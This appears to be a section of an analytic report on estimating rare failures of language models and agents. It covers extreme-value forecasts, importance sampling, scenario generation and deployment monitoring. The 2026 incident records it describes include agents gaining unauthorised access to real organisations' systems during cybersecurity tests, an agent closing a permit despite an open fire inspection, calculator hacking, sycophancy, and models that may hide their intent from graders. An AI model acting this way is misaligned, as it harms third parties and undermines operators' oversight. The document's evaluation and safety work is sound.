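To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

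The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and the developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be very wrong.

For these results, only one fixed sentence per substance counted as the harmful answer. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a telltale word, which is closer to measuring the actual risk. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would produce such answers more than half the time. The team also forecast how often models choose self-serving options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. However, a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does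 as an agent.

The experiments have two limits that matter for clause 11. They reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 queries to 100 million spans five. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when people start using the model differently.

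Angell and colleagues worked on a different weakness, the cost of measuring *p* when many different answers would count as harmful. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered version, and correct for the alteration:

estimated p = average of (h × probability under the real model / probability under the altered model)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in 10. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as a thousandth of one. In 500 samples the researchers would see about 50, so they would estimate the real model's rate as 50 / 1,000 / 500 = 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would probably have produced none.

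This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the team tested it only on small models and single answers. An AI judge also decided what was harmful, and such judges make mistakes. The team's forecast for new queries was less ambitious than that of Jones and colleagues. The team used 30% of about 7,700 reworded requests to predict results for the other 70%. Since the split was random, versions of most of the original requests probably appeared in both parts.

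*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probability of even rarer events, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, much as ISO's formula does for harm from unnecessary braking. It also proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to choose which prompts to run again after the first few runs show no failures. This helps to find failures but doesn't estimate how common they are.

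All these methods need somebody to define the bad behaviour first. They can find unknown triggers of a known kind of behaviour, which make up a large part of ISO's area 3, but not a kind of behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

### Asking a model to invent the scenarios

An engineer might hope that a language model could supply the missing kinds of scenario. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that generates scenarios for agents, plays them out and judges the results. In one scenario, an agent prepares the closing paperwork for a building permit. The summary lists every inspection as passed, but the source records show that the fire inspection is still open. An AI playing the user urges the agent to hurry, and the agent closes the permit even though it has read the records.

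The team defined 16 categories of risk, such as misleading context and gradual drift from the goal. Human experts wrote seven scenarios for each category. GPT-5.4 used these to write 100 more per category, of which 60 remained after filtering. Together with the human-written scenarios, this made 1,072, which the team ran on 12 agents under two sets of instructions. The AI judge rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe, and the rate for individual agents ranged from under 10% to over 80%.

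The simulated user applied pressure in every run, so the 47.1% is not a failure rate for agents in use. The figures are better suited to comparing agents or instructions. For example, an explicit safety warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models.

The system is designed to find new instances of the 16 categories, not new categories. Each category comes with a description of the safe path, the risky path and the judging criteria, and the filter removes candidates with serious boundary problems, so it would probably have removed a scenario that fitted no category. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, built the tools, played the user and served as the main judge, so anything it tends to overlook could be missing at every stage. Three other AI judges mostly agreed with its verdicts, but they judged the same scenarios.

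Searching records of real use seems a better way to find new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues went back to GPT-5.1, and their automated audit of simulated conversations found calculator hacking, which nobody had been tracking when the model was released. This is only one success, and it involved hindsight and a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and its audit after release found none that did. At 100 million conversations a day, a new kind just below that rate would still occur almost 3,000 times a day.

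### Two records from 2026

In July 2026, two organisations that test AI models learned that their own tests contained unsafe scenarios they had not identified. Both cases involved models doing cybersecurity exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open.

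The incidents could happen without any component breaking. The models pursued the goal of the exercise in an environment that differed from its description, which in ISO's terms looks mainly like an insufficiency of specification. Anthropic likewise considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it accepts that one model went further than it should have. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but the false instructions given to the models strongly support its view.

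Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This is not a good estimate of how often Claude models reach real systems, because the total probably includes many runs in which the model had no working connection or no reason to look for one. The share of open-connection runs that went wrong would be more useful, but Anthropic's count doesn't include it.

The count was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a batch that its automated search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, 2026). Further analysis found no others as serious (SecurityWeek, 2026). The records had existed for up to six months, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed an incident. A scenario can therefore remain unknown even when the developer has a complete recording of it.

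The second record comes from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran an exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
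| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% is not the rate for any of these models, and it depends on how many runs each one got. The zero rate for the other five is also weak evidence, since 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to almost 7%.

The runs also weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, although this doesn't explain all of the behaviour. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

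Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a follow-up in which Anthropic restarted the exercise from one moment in the record. Mythos 5 repeated its most serious action in 83% of the replays, while three other models took it in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only to runs that reach that moment, so a developer who wanted the rate for whole runs would have to multiply it by the probability of reaching it.

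The two records therefore give rates of 1 in 12 and 1 in 23,500 for roughly similar behaviour, and neither rate applies to the office agent. The records do show that a capable agent with a hard task and an open connection can act well outside what its operators intended. That is enough evidence for a company to move the scenario into area 2 and analyse its own agent's connections, but not to calculate how often that agent will misbehave.

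### Who judges the argument

For voice control, the reviewer under clause 12 has to judge whether this model is safe enough in this car. General-purpose models are often reviewed differently. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for the most advanced models have focused almost exclusively on large-scale risks from a model's capabilities, without considering any particular use. A chat assistant could pass such a review and still be a poor choice for a pharmacy.

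Outside review of developers' own arguments is becoming more common, though the terms vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can check its reasoning but cannot tell whether it left something out.

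A second review was based on much more access, including to extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Such disagreement is useful to a regulator, and it became known because someone outside the company could examine the evidence. METR published its review in November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

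### Watching a model in use

Car makers learn about new scenarios from their fleets, and model developers can learn about them from conversations. Model developers can also respond faster. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update three days after finishing the rollout, whereas Waymo needed 12 days just to install its school bus fix. A developer can also run recorded conversations through a repaired model within a day, although the recorded users can't react to the new answers.

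Staged release works much as it does for robotaxis. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million uses and the developer needs three days to withdraw the model after the first failure.

| | All users | 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 100 million | 1 million |
| Average time to the first event | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Further events before withdrawal | 30 | 0.3 |

Two weeks without a failure among 1% of users amount to 14 million failure-free uses. By the zero-event rule, full release could still cause up to about 21 failures a day. This estimate also holds only if the small group resembles the rest of the users, and the first users of a new model are often enthusiasts or selected partners.

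Failures are harder to recognise in a chat assistant than in a car. A robotaxi that hits something leaves physical evidence, but a user may thank the assistant for bad medical advice and follow it a week later, leaving no sign of harm in the conversation. Automated graders can look for dangerous advice, but at 100 million conversations a day, a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 would raise 100,000 false alarms, with the 10 real cases mixed in. Graders looking for deception also often depend on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Their data excluded business customers and temporary chats, so it would have missed a failure confined to those.

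Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring how close the model comes to failing, as well as actual failures. A developer could track the highest probability of a dangerous answer among recent queries and react when it rises, before anyone receives such an answer. Like near-miss analysis in traffic, this can only warn of failures that develop gradually out of ordinary use.

Agents need faster monitoring than chat assistants. A developer who finds a bad answer the next morning may still be able to contact the user, but can't recall a payment that an agent sent overnight. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, the unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

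### Why more use doesn't always help

There is a good case for learning about ordinary failures from use. A car fleet may need years to collect 300 million miles, while a popular chat assistant handles 300 million conversations in three days. If none of those conversations goes wrong, and graders would have noticed any that did, the failure rate for that model and that mix of uses is below 1 in 100 million. The developer can repeat this measurement for every new version. For wrong answers that users can correct, this is probably better evidence than any car maker has about rare events.

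The case fails when a single event would be intolerable, for example if a model helped someone cause mass deaths. The data would arrive too late, since the developer would learn about the failure from the disaster. The developer would also need too much data. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the chance of such an event in the coming year is below 1%. By the zero-event rule, this takes 3 / 0.01 = 300 times as many uses without such an event as the coming year will bring. At 100 million uses a day, that is about 11 trillion uses, or 300 years of use. Doubling the number of users would not shorten this time, because the developer would collect data twice as fast but also need twice as much.

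Testing before release doesn't close a gap of this size. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably miss it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of deployment simulation. Extreme-value forecasts can estimate rarer failures, but their typical error of one or two orders of magnitude is too large when a failure must almost never happen. The calculation also assumes that events happen by chance, which isn't true of deliberate misuse.

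For such events, a developer can try to argue that the model is unable to provide the dangerous help, so nobody needs to know how often it would. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and the developer then has to rely on barriers outside the model. For the office agent, these are fairly simple. The company can close every connection the job doesn't require and keep backups that the agent can't delete. AISI's models had few such barriers. The most serious attempts failed largely because people noticed something suspicious, and AISI says several failed only narrowly.
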